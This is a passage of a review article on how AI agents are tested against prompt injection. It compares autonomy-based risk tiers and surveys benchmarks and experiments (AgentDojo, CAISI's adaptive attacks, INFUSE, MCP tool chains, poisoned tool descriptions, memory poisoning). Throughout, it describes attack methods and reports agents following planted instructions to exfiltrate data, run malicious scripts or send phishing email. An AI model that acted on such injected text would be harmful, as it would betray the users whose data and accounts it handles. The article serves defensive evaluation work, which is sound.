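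For coding assistants, ARC replaces its general checklist with one of 20 risk factors, which Liu and colleagues drew from disclosed incidents. These include prompt injection, instructions hidden in invisible characters, leaked credentials and ways around code review. A red team could turn most of them into test cases. Like the general checklist, this one affects the recommended controls but not the tier, so ARC does not recommend harder testing for a more exposed assistant.

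The remaining schemes scale controls. The table shows what each one specifies about testing itself.

| Scheme | Who tests | When | Attacks set for each level | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five user roles (L1–L5) | A third party, to certify the level | Before certification and after changes | None | Evidence that the agent stays at or below its level |
| Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) | Not stated | Not stated | None | The organisation's judgement that it can accept the risk |
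| ARC tiers | A third party, in Tier 3 | Not stated | None | Possibly board approval, in Tier 3 |
| Agency-Risk Index | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| AWS scopes | Not stated | "Regular" in Scopes 3 and 4 | None | Not stated |
| NVIDIA levels | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |

MI9 monitors agents in higher bands more often, applies more of its components to them, and contains them more strictly after a violation, for example by taking away their tools or moving them to an isolated environment. NVIDIA uses the autonomy level to decide how much effort to put into threat modelling. Developers of a Level 1 system can trace the flow of data by hand and reorder the steps to keep untrusted text away from sensitive tools. For Level 3, NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when the agent retrieves it. It also recommends taint tracing, which marks a run once untrusted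 data has entered it and then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. A tester could check whether these defences work, but NVIDIA sets no schedule for such tests.

In another post, AWS says its matrix is meant to help organisations "calibrate the rigor of these controls" to a system's autonomy. It gives only two general pieces of advice on testing: for Scope 3, regular checks that the agent remains aligned with its original objectives, and for Scope 4, the same checks "through systematic testing". AWS also advises starting in Scope 1 or 2 and advancing as confidence and security capabilities grow. It doesn't specify a test result that would justify advancing, so a team could move up simply because nothing bad had happened yet.

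According to the legal publisher Mondaq, Singapore's framework recommends that organisations test agents for task accuracy, policy compliance and robustness before release, deploy them gradually and keep monitoring them. Testing task accuracy is functional validation. Testing robustness could include adversarial testing, but an organisation might also satisfy that criterion with misspelt requests and broken tools. Fintech News Singapore reported at the launch that IMDA planned separate guidelines on testing agents for safety and reliability.

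### Placing the coding agent

On the scale of user roles, the coding agent is probably at L4, because it plans and writes the fix alone and a person approves the consequential step. If the reviewer usually sends comments and the agent revises its work, L3 fits as well. Zheng and colleagues would place it at A3. They give almost this example: an agent's commits to a code repository can count as reversible, unlike commands to a chemical plant.

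The merge matters less in AWS's guidance for the public sector, which puts an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can take any action that modifies state without a person approving that specific action. Opening a pull request creates a branch and a public proposal, and nobody approves either beforehand, so the agent is in Scope 3. A team that considered only the merge would have chosen Scope 2.

All three scales therefore put the agent at the middle or above, and all account for the fact that it acts before anyone checks its work. They differ in which facts could change its position. Suppose the project's automation starts the agent whenever someone posts an issue, without a maintainer assigning the task. On the AWS matrix, this moves the agent towards Scope 4, where agents start work in response to events. Its allowed level need not change, since the supervision and the ability to revert a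 commit are unchanged. The scale of user roles becomes harder to apply, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That is now the stranger who posted the issue, while the approver is a maintainer who requested nothing.

This small change in the automation matters for injection testing because an attacker no longer has to wait for a maintainer to choose the right issue, and can try again by posting another one.

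The other scales give the agent a wider range of ratings. NVIDIA's scale would put it at Level 3, the highest, because the model chooses its own tools and can loop, even if a human merges the code at the end. Under ARC, the tier depends on the project. If the code is public, a bad change could affect people outside the organisation, so the agent scores 3 for the spread of damage and falls in Tier 3. The same agent on a small internal project might be in Tier 2.

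The Agency-Risk Index places the agent lowest. An agent that plans well but remembers little between tasks could plausibly score 7 for autonomy, 6 for adaptability and 3 for continuity, a total of 16 out of 36, or 0.44, in the semi-agentic band. If the maintainers stopped reviewing the agent's changes and let it merge them itself, its decision-authority score would rise from 1 to 3 and the index to 0.50, still in the same band. Keeping the review but giving the agent persistent memory could add four points and raise the index to 0.56, in the next band. Memory deserves testing, but the index rises so little when the only human check is removed that it would be a poor guide to how hard to test this agent.

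### Is autonomy the right thing to measure?

The argument for testing autonomous agents more deeply is that people catch some of an agent's harmful actions, so more of them go through when there is less review. If nobody will catch a mistake after release, the team should try harder to find it beforehand. This applies to both hijacking and ordinary errors. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* gives the example of a camera system that monitors a shop entrance, which it considers riskier as a fully autonomous agent than under supervision because its errors could have more impact.

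The protection that human review provides depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers catch. For planted text in an issue to cause harm, the agent has to read it, the model has to follow it, the agent's permissions have to allow the resulting action, and nobody must stop that action in time. Human review mainly affects the last condition. If a hijacked agent opens 100 harmful pull requests and the reviewer rejects 90, removing the review raises the number that get through from 10 to 100. If the reviewer rejects only 20, removing it raises the number from 80 to 100. Teams with these two reviewers would report the same level of autonomy, and none of the schemes requires them to measure how many harmful requests their reviewers reject.

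Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question at L4, and ask how to detect an agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also criticise safety frameworks that would treat an L5 agent able to earn money alone as more dangerous than an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. AWS recommends regular training for the people who approve actions in Scope 2. Both positions imply that tests should cover the reviewer as well as the agent. With the organisation's consent, a red team could place harmful but plausible pull requests among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer approves. Until somebody has done this, requiring a human to merge the agent's changes is a weak reason for testing the agent lightly.

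Reviewers also see only what is submitted to them. Our coding agent may run the project's code and read credentials long before it opens a pull request. If an injection makes it send a credential to an outsider, even a careful review of the final change comes too late, and reverting the change does not undo the leak. The data-repair system at ExxonMobil shows a related difficulty. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by saying that the system's repairs are reversible. They also warn that an ungoverned repair could silently reduce data quality, in which case people would not know to reverse it.

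#### Permissions, exposure and irreversibility

NVIDIA raises the main objection to these proposals: "Increasing autonomy levels do not inherently represent increasing risk." In its experience, the risk comes mostly from the tools. A fully autonomous agent with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe if someone validates its output, while a simple fixed sequence of steps can be dangerous if untrusted text reaches a tool that sends money or email.

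Suppose a team has two coding agents and one week for injection testing. The first agent merges its own corrections to an internal project's documentation, and only employees can write anything it reads. The second waits for approval of every change, but it reads issues from the public and holds a credential that can publish new versions of the software. The first agent has more autonomy on every scale based on human approval, but outsiders have no obvious way to inject text into it, and the worst likely result is a bad page of instructions. The team should spend most of the week testing the second agent.

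The scales are worst at accounting for exposure to untrusted text. None of ARC's twelve dimensions records who can write to the material an agent reads, though the number of outside systems the agent reaches gives some indication. The Agency-Risk Index scores planning, learning and memory, but not exposure or the damage a tool could do. NVIDIA's method centres on untrusted data but traces it within each level, so two Level 3 agents can differ completely in their exposure.

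NVIDIA gives defenders of autonomy scales a good reply to part of this objection, which is that more autonomy makes it harder to work out where untrusted data can go. Testers can examine every path through a Level 1 or Level 2 system, but they can only sample the paths of a Level 3 agent, and a small sample from ten million sequences leaves many untested. More freedom to choose a path is therefore a reason to run more tests, even if the possible harm stays the same. This reply supports NVIDIA's scale better than Feng and colleagues' scale, because a freely looping agent needs a large sample of runs whether its user is an approver or an observer.

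Some approaches consider other factors alongside autonomy. IMDA includes scope and reversibility, AWS includes agency, and ExxonMobil's reviewers consider impact and reversibility before they choose a level. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding more dimensions to the AWS matrix. The dispute is therefore more about whether one number should represent all these factors than about whether factors other than autonomy matter.

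#### One agent, several tiers

Even on a good scale, a single level may not describe a whole agent. The coding agent reads issues and runs code without supervision, opens pull requests that people see afterwards, and cannot merge anything. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, running code might belong at A4 if its effects reach outside the sandbox, while merging is close to A2, since the agent only recommends it.

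Some proposals give an agent the highest tier that any of its actions deserves. AWS's rule about state changes and ARC's rule about a single score of 3 both do this. ARC also gives a system of several agents the highest tier among them. This approach is cautious, but it does little to distinguish one agent from another. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent as examples, and four fall in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A company that applied the same rule to all its agents could find that most of them need the most rigorous treatment, with no indication of where to begin.

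A team can instead assign levels to actions. Zheng and colleagues allow for this in the oil-well system, where individual workflows may advance to A3 while the rest remains advisory. A team testing the coding agent could list the actions it can take and note for each one whether text from the public can influence it, what permission it uses, who sees it before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. Running code with a publishing credential would come first, because a stranger can influence it, nobody checks it in advance, and the effects may be permanent. Making this list takes more work than choosing a number from one to five, but testers can use it to identify which forbidden actions to look for, and the team needs most of it anyway for a threat model.

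On balance, the objection seems right about priorities. Permissions and exposure are better guides than autonomy to which agents need deep injection tests. Autonomy is more useful for designing those tests, including deciding how many runs to sample and whether to examine the agent's questions, the people who approve its actions or the alarms that would alert an observer. AWS similarly expects people's work to shift from approving actions in the lower scopes to auditing and validating systems in the higher ones.

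### Evidence that the levels predict harm

This judgement rests on argument, because no one who proposed these schemes has compared an agent's level with the harm it later caused. Wang and colleagues ran the largest experiment, testing MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs of agents misbehaving in them, and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, against 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. The experiment did not test whether agents with a higher Agency-Risk Index commit more violations or do more damage, and Wang and colleagues leave adversarial tests of MI9's own mechanisms to future work.

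Zheng and colleagues say that their two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness. They report no incidents or near misses, and no comparison with the same system at another level, so the deployments show little more than that reviewers can use the scale. They plan to study how judgements about levels vary across applications. NVIDIA cites its early experience securing such systems, and AWS cites its work with customers, but neither gives figures.

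ARC's examples offer some evidence that its rubric can be applied inconsistently, although Liu and colleagues did not present them that way. The scores are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that different users may interpret the rubric differently. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and the rubric gives a 3 to any agent with full authority to execute transactions. Yet their example transaction agent scores only 1 for the actions it may take, which the rubric reserves for agents that read or advise. A 3 would have moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Similarly, one table lists Tier 1 as the expected tier for a code-completion tool, but the worked example puts it in Tier 2 because it keeps some memory and sees internal code. Teams that want lighter testing would have plenty of room to choose lower scores.

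A proper check would be difficult but possible. Several teams could score the same agents independently to see whether they agree. Researchers could then run the same set of adaptive attacks on agents at different levels, record incidents after release, and test whether knowing an agent's level improves predictions based on its permissions and exposure. They would need to account for the controls, because if agents at the top level had few incidents, the level might be wrong or the extra precautions might have worked.

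People who set priorities in the field also treat this work as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Its list of the most cost-effective projects ranks specifications for rigorous red teaming second and a risk management framework for agentic AI fourth. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and they disclose that it could benefit from such specifications.

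## Laboratory tests in simulated tool environments

To compare how different agents respond to the same attacks, researchers need a setting they can reset after every run, and most of them simulate one. The agent gets tools that behave like a mailbox or a bank account, but the messages are invented and no money moves. The best-known benchmark of this kind is AgentDojo, which CAISI used for its experiments. Researchers still use it; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, tested 13 models from six providers on it.

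### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four environments, each with its own tools and invented data. Each environment includes user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as getting the agent to send the attacker a security code from the user's inbox. Every combination of a user task and an injection task from the same environment is a test case.

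| Environment | Example of a user task | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Count today's appointments | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Pay a bill saved as a file | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

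The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each test, the program fills the placeholders with the attacker's text and runs the agent on the user task. The wording of the attack is separate from its goal, so a researcher can try new wording without changing anything else.

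Short programs then score the run by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a strong injection might hijack the judge too. They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
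- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user task despite the attack, without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and only the first two measures would show that it was useless. One defence in the 2024 tests stopped the agent whenever a detector suspected an injection, and it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence made the model choose its tools before it read anything untrusted. This cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

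The measures can also mislead when models differ in ability. In 2024, attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, partly because weaker models followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task. AgentDojo can help separate resistance from inability by giving the agent each injection task as an ordinary request and checking whether the agent can complete it.

Two other early benchmarks offered less interaction. InjecAgent, from 2024, gave a model a single tool output that already contained the attack, so the model never had to plan which tools to call. Agent Security Bench covered a wide range of attacks and defences but ran them in scripted settings (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *INFUSE*).

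### CAISI's experiments

In January 2025, CAISI published its AgentDojo experiments on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding injection tasks for three serious risks that the original version did not test. In the first, the agent had a command line on a simulated user's computer, and the attacker tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. In the second, the attacker tried to make the agent steal data in bulk, such as all the user's cloud files. In the third, the attacker tried to make it send a personalised email with a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the malicious instructions in all three areas.

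Next, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They developed them on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on the rest, so the improvement cannot come from wording that happened to suit the tasks used in development.

The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment. This is plausible, but all four environments run on the same framework, and the tests used the same model throughout. Transfer from a simulated mailbox to a simulated bank is weaker evidence than transfer to a different product would be.

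#### Why the average misleads

CAISI then looked at five injection tasks separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious script;
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code;
- sending a phishing email to each person the user was meeting that day;
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

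The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks were well above that and others well below. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. The malicious script was the most worrying of the five tasks because it combined a high success rate with serious consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since one success could do great damage.

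The rise to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times seems large, but it is much smaller than the first figure would lead one to expect. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be

0.43²⁵ ≈ 0.0000000007

which is less than one in a billion. Practically every attack would have succeeded at least once, and the average would have been close to 100%.

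No single rate fits both results. A rate of about 6% per attempt would produce 80% after 25 attempts, but then the first attempt would succeed only 6% of the time. A mixture of easy and hard cases does fit. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attack has a 76% chance of working in three-quarters of cases and a 1% chance in the rest:

- one attempt: 0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 57%
- 25 attempts: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.99²⁵) ≈ 81%

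Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them must include a sizeable group of cases in which the agent rarely follows the injected instructions. Success rates could vary with the injection task, the user task paired with it, or both. CAISI's separate results show that at least some of the variation is between injection tasks.

This affects how many times a test needs to be repeated. In the easy cases of the illustration, a few attempts are enough to reveal the weakness. In the hard cases, a single attempt would almost always fail and make the agent look safe, yet an attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

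### Fixed and adaptive attacks

CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from one model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues tested several of the defences on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's request and the untrusted text, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. They also tested four detectors that screen text for injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against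 three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

People were better attackers than the automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they collectively broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%. Their 100% success rate means that at least one person in a large group succeeded each time, so it is a poor guide to what one attacker would achieve with one attempt.

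These results do not predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attacks on the detectors could use the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider may not see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also warn that the figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. The results still undermine the original claims. A near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark showed mainly that the defence stopped the attacks in that benchmark.

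Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because both face the same attacks and the attacker's skill cannot explain a difference in the results. CAISI found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did, a real improvement even though new attacks got through. Fixed tests are also easy enough to repeat after every change. Adaptive tests depend on the attackers' skill, time and information, so two adaptive results are comparable only if those were similar. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that combines the strengths of both by adapting the attacks while isolating individual variables.

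It is sensible to use fixed attacks to catch regressions and adaptive attacks to decide how much to rely on the agent. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, no test can prove a defence robust, and the best possible result is that it survives an honest effort to break it.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks address some of AgentDojo's limits by making the agent's work more realistic or by broadening what counts as an attack.

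INFUSE, which Nguyen and colleagues released in October 2026, gives the agent a command line inside an isolated container instead of simulated office tools. It has 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and 56 attacks hidden in places like file names, configuration files and the output of programs. Across 19 models without added defences, a language-model judge found that the attack had influenced the agent's actions in an average of 19.6% of runs, while automatic checks found concrete damage in an average of 15.4%.

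The results again show why a benchmark should measure usefulness alongside attack success. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but the judge found it compromised in 26.3%. It often carried out the injected instruction along with the user's work, treating it as a legitimate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest compromise rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. All three models have since been superseded.

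Nguyen and colleagues also tested several defences on attacks and tasks chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable to them. Explicit instructions to ignore injections cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two separate guard models only cut it to about 44%. The instructions raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for one model but lowered it by 16.9 for another. Since the attacks did not adapt to the defences, the 14.3% may be too low, like the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

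#### Attacks that keep the user's task

In most benchmarks, the attacker tries to make the agent do an additional or different job. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that change the outcome of the job the user asked for. In one example, an agent at an online marketplace settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false claim that supports a refund of $1,074.99. If the agent believes the claim, it still settles the dispute and calls the refund tool, but it pays the buyer too much.

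The evidence may contain no instruction, so Zhang and colleagues define an injection by authority, as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. If the user asked only why a buyer wants a refund, a buyer who lies about the reason is spreading misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for it. A buyer who tries to set the refund amount is attempting an injection. To keep this boundary clear, the user's request in each of the 90 cases specifies which source settles the matter.

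A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4% across five models. Attacks that misrepresented the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time, and those that misrepresented what an observed value meant succeeded 9.5% of the time. A defence that restricts tool calls lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the harmful call used the tool that the task required. Debenedetti and colleagues had anticipated this gap in 2024 with the example of a hotel listing that tricks an agent into recommending the hotel. A team that tests its defences only with attacks that redirect the agent could easily miss this gap.

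Another recent benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). If all the instructions in a benchmark's retrieved documents were hostile, a defence that ignored every one would score very well but fail at real work that involves following a setup guide.

#### Vendors' benchmarks

Security companies have also published benchmarks on which models do worse. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), produced for the vendor Alice, tested eight models on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company advertises the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, and calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

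These companies benefit when agents appear vulnerable, and a benchmark built to achieve high attack success rates cannot show how often a typical attack works. It can still show that a successful attack exists, which is useful to a team whose own tests found none. ENT-IPI Bench and INFUSE used different models, tasks and attacks, so the gap between their results (most scenarios failing in the first, an average of 19.6% in the second) does not mean that agents became less secure between the two.

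### When the benchmark itself is wrong

These rates are accurate only if the benchmark delivers the attacks and scores them correctly. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark that did neither. The program recognised only four labels for where to put the planted text. It silently skipped the 39 of 43 attacks that used other labels, so they never reached the agent, but it still counted them as attacks.

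The scoring was also faulty because it recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. An agent that queried a database because the user had asked it to could therefore count as hijacked. Shaw scored the same 258 runs with this rule and again by checking the details of each call. The attack success rate was 21.7% with the faulty rule and 1.2%, or three runs, with the detailed check. One small model had a published rate of 62.8% but a rate of 0% after Shaw corrected the benchmark, even though it had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks.

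An audit of one benchmark does not show how common such faults are. AgentDojo's checks on the final state of the environment should avoid this scoring error, although CAISI found other bugs in its scenarios. Shaw's remedies are easy to adopt. The test program should not start if it cannot place the attack where the agent will read it, and it should save a full record of every run so that others can rescore it.

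Small samples are a further problem. In Shaw's corrected test, one of 43 attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Terra, a rate of 2.3%. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 12%, which is too wide to distinguish a very resistant agent from a moderately vulnerable one. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a large improvement, such as a drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%, takes 62 attack scenarios for each version. A team that runs only 20 attacks could easily mistake chance variation for a better defence.

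### From a simulation to a deployed agent

Even an accurate rate from a large sample describes only one combination of model, tools and surrounding software. To test how much that combination matters, Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE's simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that people use for real work. With the same model and task, only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

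This result shows that a team can't assume a benchmark score applies to its own product, even if the product uses the same model. It does not show that the products are 78% safer. Nguyen and colleagues repeated only attacks that had already worked in the test program, and some of those would probably have failed on a second try there too, because models vary from run to run. They also did not look for attacks that fail in the test program but work in the products.

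Permissions are another part of the difference. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) ran six small models in a system whose mail tool rejected any address outside the company. Depending on the model, hidden instructions succeeded in zero to six of 12 attempts, but no email left the company. The model that never followed a hidden instruction tried 18 times to send company data outside because its users asked it to, and the tool refused each time. Scoring the models alone would have ranked this one safest and missed the control that prevented the leak. The control did not stop four of the models from sending a total of 47 emails that nobody had asked for to people inside the company. Simulated tools can include such controls, but the results carry over only if the controls match the real system's permissions.

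Simulations also test only the entry points their designers thought of. AgentDojo puts attacks in its placeholders, and INFUSE adds many more locations, but neither can show that a particular company's agent also reads, for example, the names of calendar guests. Testers have to examine the deployed system to find such routes. Some attacks also unfold over several tools or sessions, but AgentDojo's original cases gave the agent one user task at a time and then reset it.

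A company also cannot work out how much harm to expect from a success rate alone. Zhang and colleagues chose user tasks that would lead the agent to the decision under attack, but a real attacker cannot ensure that the user will request such a task. The expected harm also depends on how often people attack the agent, how much damage a successful attack does, and whether anyone notices in time to reverse it, none of which can be measured with a simulated bank account.

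## Experiments on injections that pass through several tools, memories or agents

Suppose a user asks an assistant to list tomorrow's meetings. A guest from outside the company wrote one of the calendar entries, and its description includes a request to move a deadline in a shared project plan. The assistant reads the entry, opens the plan, changes the deadline and gives the user an accurate list of meetings. Text planted in the calendar has led the assistant to alter a document the user never mentioned.

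Injected text in one tool's output can shape an agent's later tool calls. An attacker can also put the text in a tool's description, get the agent to save it in memory for a later session, or rely on one agent to pass it to another. Researchers have run controlled experiments on all four routes, though the models they tested differ widely in age.

### From one tool's output to another tool's call

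Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a user can connect several to the same agent. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies what an attacker can do by combining tools from different servers. It assumes that every server is secure on its own and that the attacker can only write something the agent will later read.

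To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read outside content, read private data and send data out. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could do at least one of these things, but only two could do all three. A single tool is therefore rarely enough, but a user who connects a web reader, a file reader and a mail tool gives the agent all three abilities.

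They then built ten chains of three real tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which they had set to run without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. One chain worked eight times and another only once. The planted text reached the model in every attempt. The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a catalogue of music recordings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to follow a sequence of tools that have little to do with one another.

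The results depended heavily on the model. On one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while the attacks succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek-R1. Zero successes in 75 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the three attack prompts did not adapt to the target. The surrounding software also affected the results for at least one model. GPT-4.1 leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in Codex and in none of 15 in each of two other programs. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

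#### Why separate tests can pass

A team could test the assistant's calendar tool and find that it returns every entry exactly as written, then test the document tool and find that it edits only documents the user may edit. The assistant would also pass an injection test with only the calendar connected, because it could not change the plan even if the model followed the planted text exactly. The failure appears only when the assistant can both read the calendar and edit documents in the same task.

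Zhao and colleagues blame two gaps in MCP. It doesn't stop retrieved text from influencing later tool calls, and it doesn't limit the agent to the permissions its current task needs. The number of tool combinations to test also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with ten tools that read outside text and ten that change something has 20 tools to test separately but 100 pairs with one of each, not counting longer chains.

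ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes the same pattern in the law firm's own assessments of agents. Functions that seem safe alone become unsafe when combined, and tools often have more access than their purpose requires. The firm gives no figures on how common the problem is.

Checking each tool call as it happens may not catch an attack, because each call can look legitimate. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built 483 cases in which only the last of two to six tool calls does harm. In their example, an agent compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. These are direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, but a series of injected instructions could exploit the same weakness.

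Li and colleagues wrote the earlier tool calls into the conversation as if the agent had already made them, then gave an attacking model up to three turns to get the agent to make the last one. Across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. A judging model rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's prompts as harmful.

Two of their other results qualify the 91.2%. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while asking for only the final action, with no earlier steps, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The chain helped, but these older models would often have done the harm without it. On 32 tasks with real MCP tools, where the attacker had to discover what files existed, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded only 35.5% of the time. A tester who knows everything about the environment will get higher success rates than most outsiders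 could.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An agent that uses other people's tools reads text written by strangers before it does any work. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the agent's software gets a list of tools from each server, stores their descriptions without checking them, and sends them to the model with the user's request. The descriptions are meant to help the model choose a tool, but a malicious server can use them to give instructions about other tools. For example, a weather tool's description could affect how the agent edits documents, even if the user never asks about the weather.

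In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned tool description could make an agent misuse a legitimate tool. They used 1,348 cases based on 353 real tools from 45 live servers. In each case they added one poisoned description to the legitimate ones, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The poisoned tool never ran, so sandboxing it would not have stopped the attack.

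The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with reasoning on and off. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Descriptions that altered a detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, at 46.7%. Those that posed as a background check and triggered an extra action succeeded 26.7% of the time. A person who reviews only the names of the tools an agent calls would miss an altered recipient, because the agent still calls the expected tool.

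Wang and colleagues also moved attacks written for tool outputs into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that the moved attacks failed because they didn't include instructions on when to act. A team that tests descriptions with attacks written for outputs could therefore see a low success rate even if the model is vulnerable to attacks written for descriptions.

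All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates do not describe current agents. Its definition of success also leaves out a serious outcome, the agent calling the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed. *SEAL* (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and found that the attacker usually succeeded in causing harm once the agent had chosen the malicious tool, because the tool's code ran automatically. A test of poisoned descriptions should therefore count calls to the poisoned tool as well as the outcomes MCPTox counts as successes.

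### Instructions saved in memory

Many agents keep notes about their users and past work for use in later sessions. If the assistant saves a note that the guest's company sets the project's deadlines, it may still apply that rule a month after the meeting. This requires the assistant to write the planted text to memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately on six models released by early 2026. It paired documents with false memories for the agent to store, and 200 of the 700 pairs aimed to change the agent's actions. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of these 200 false memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

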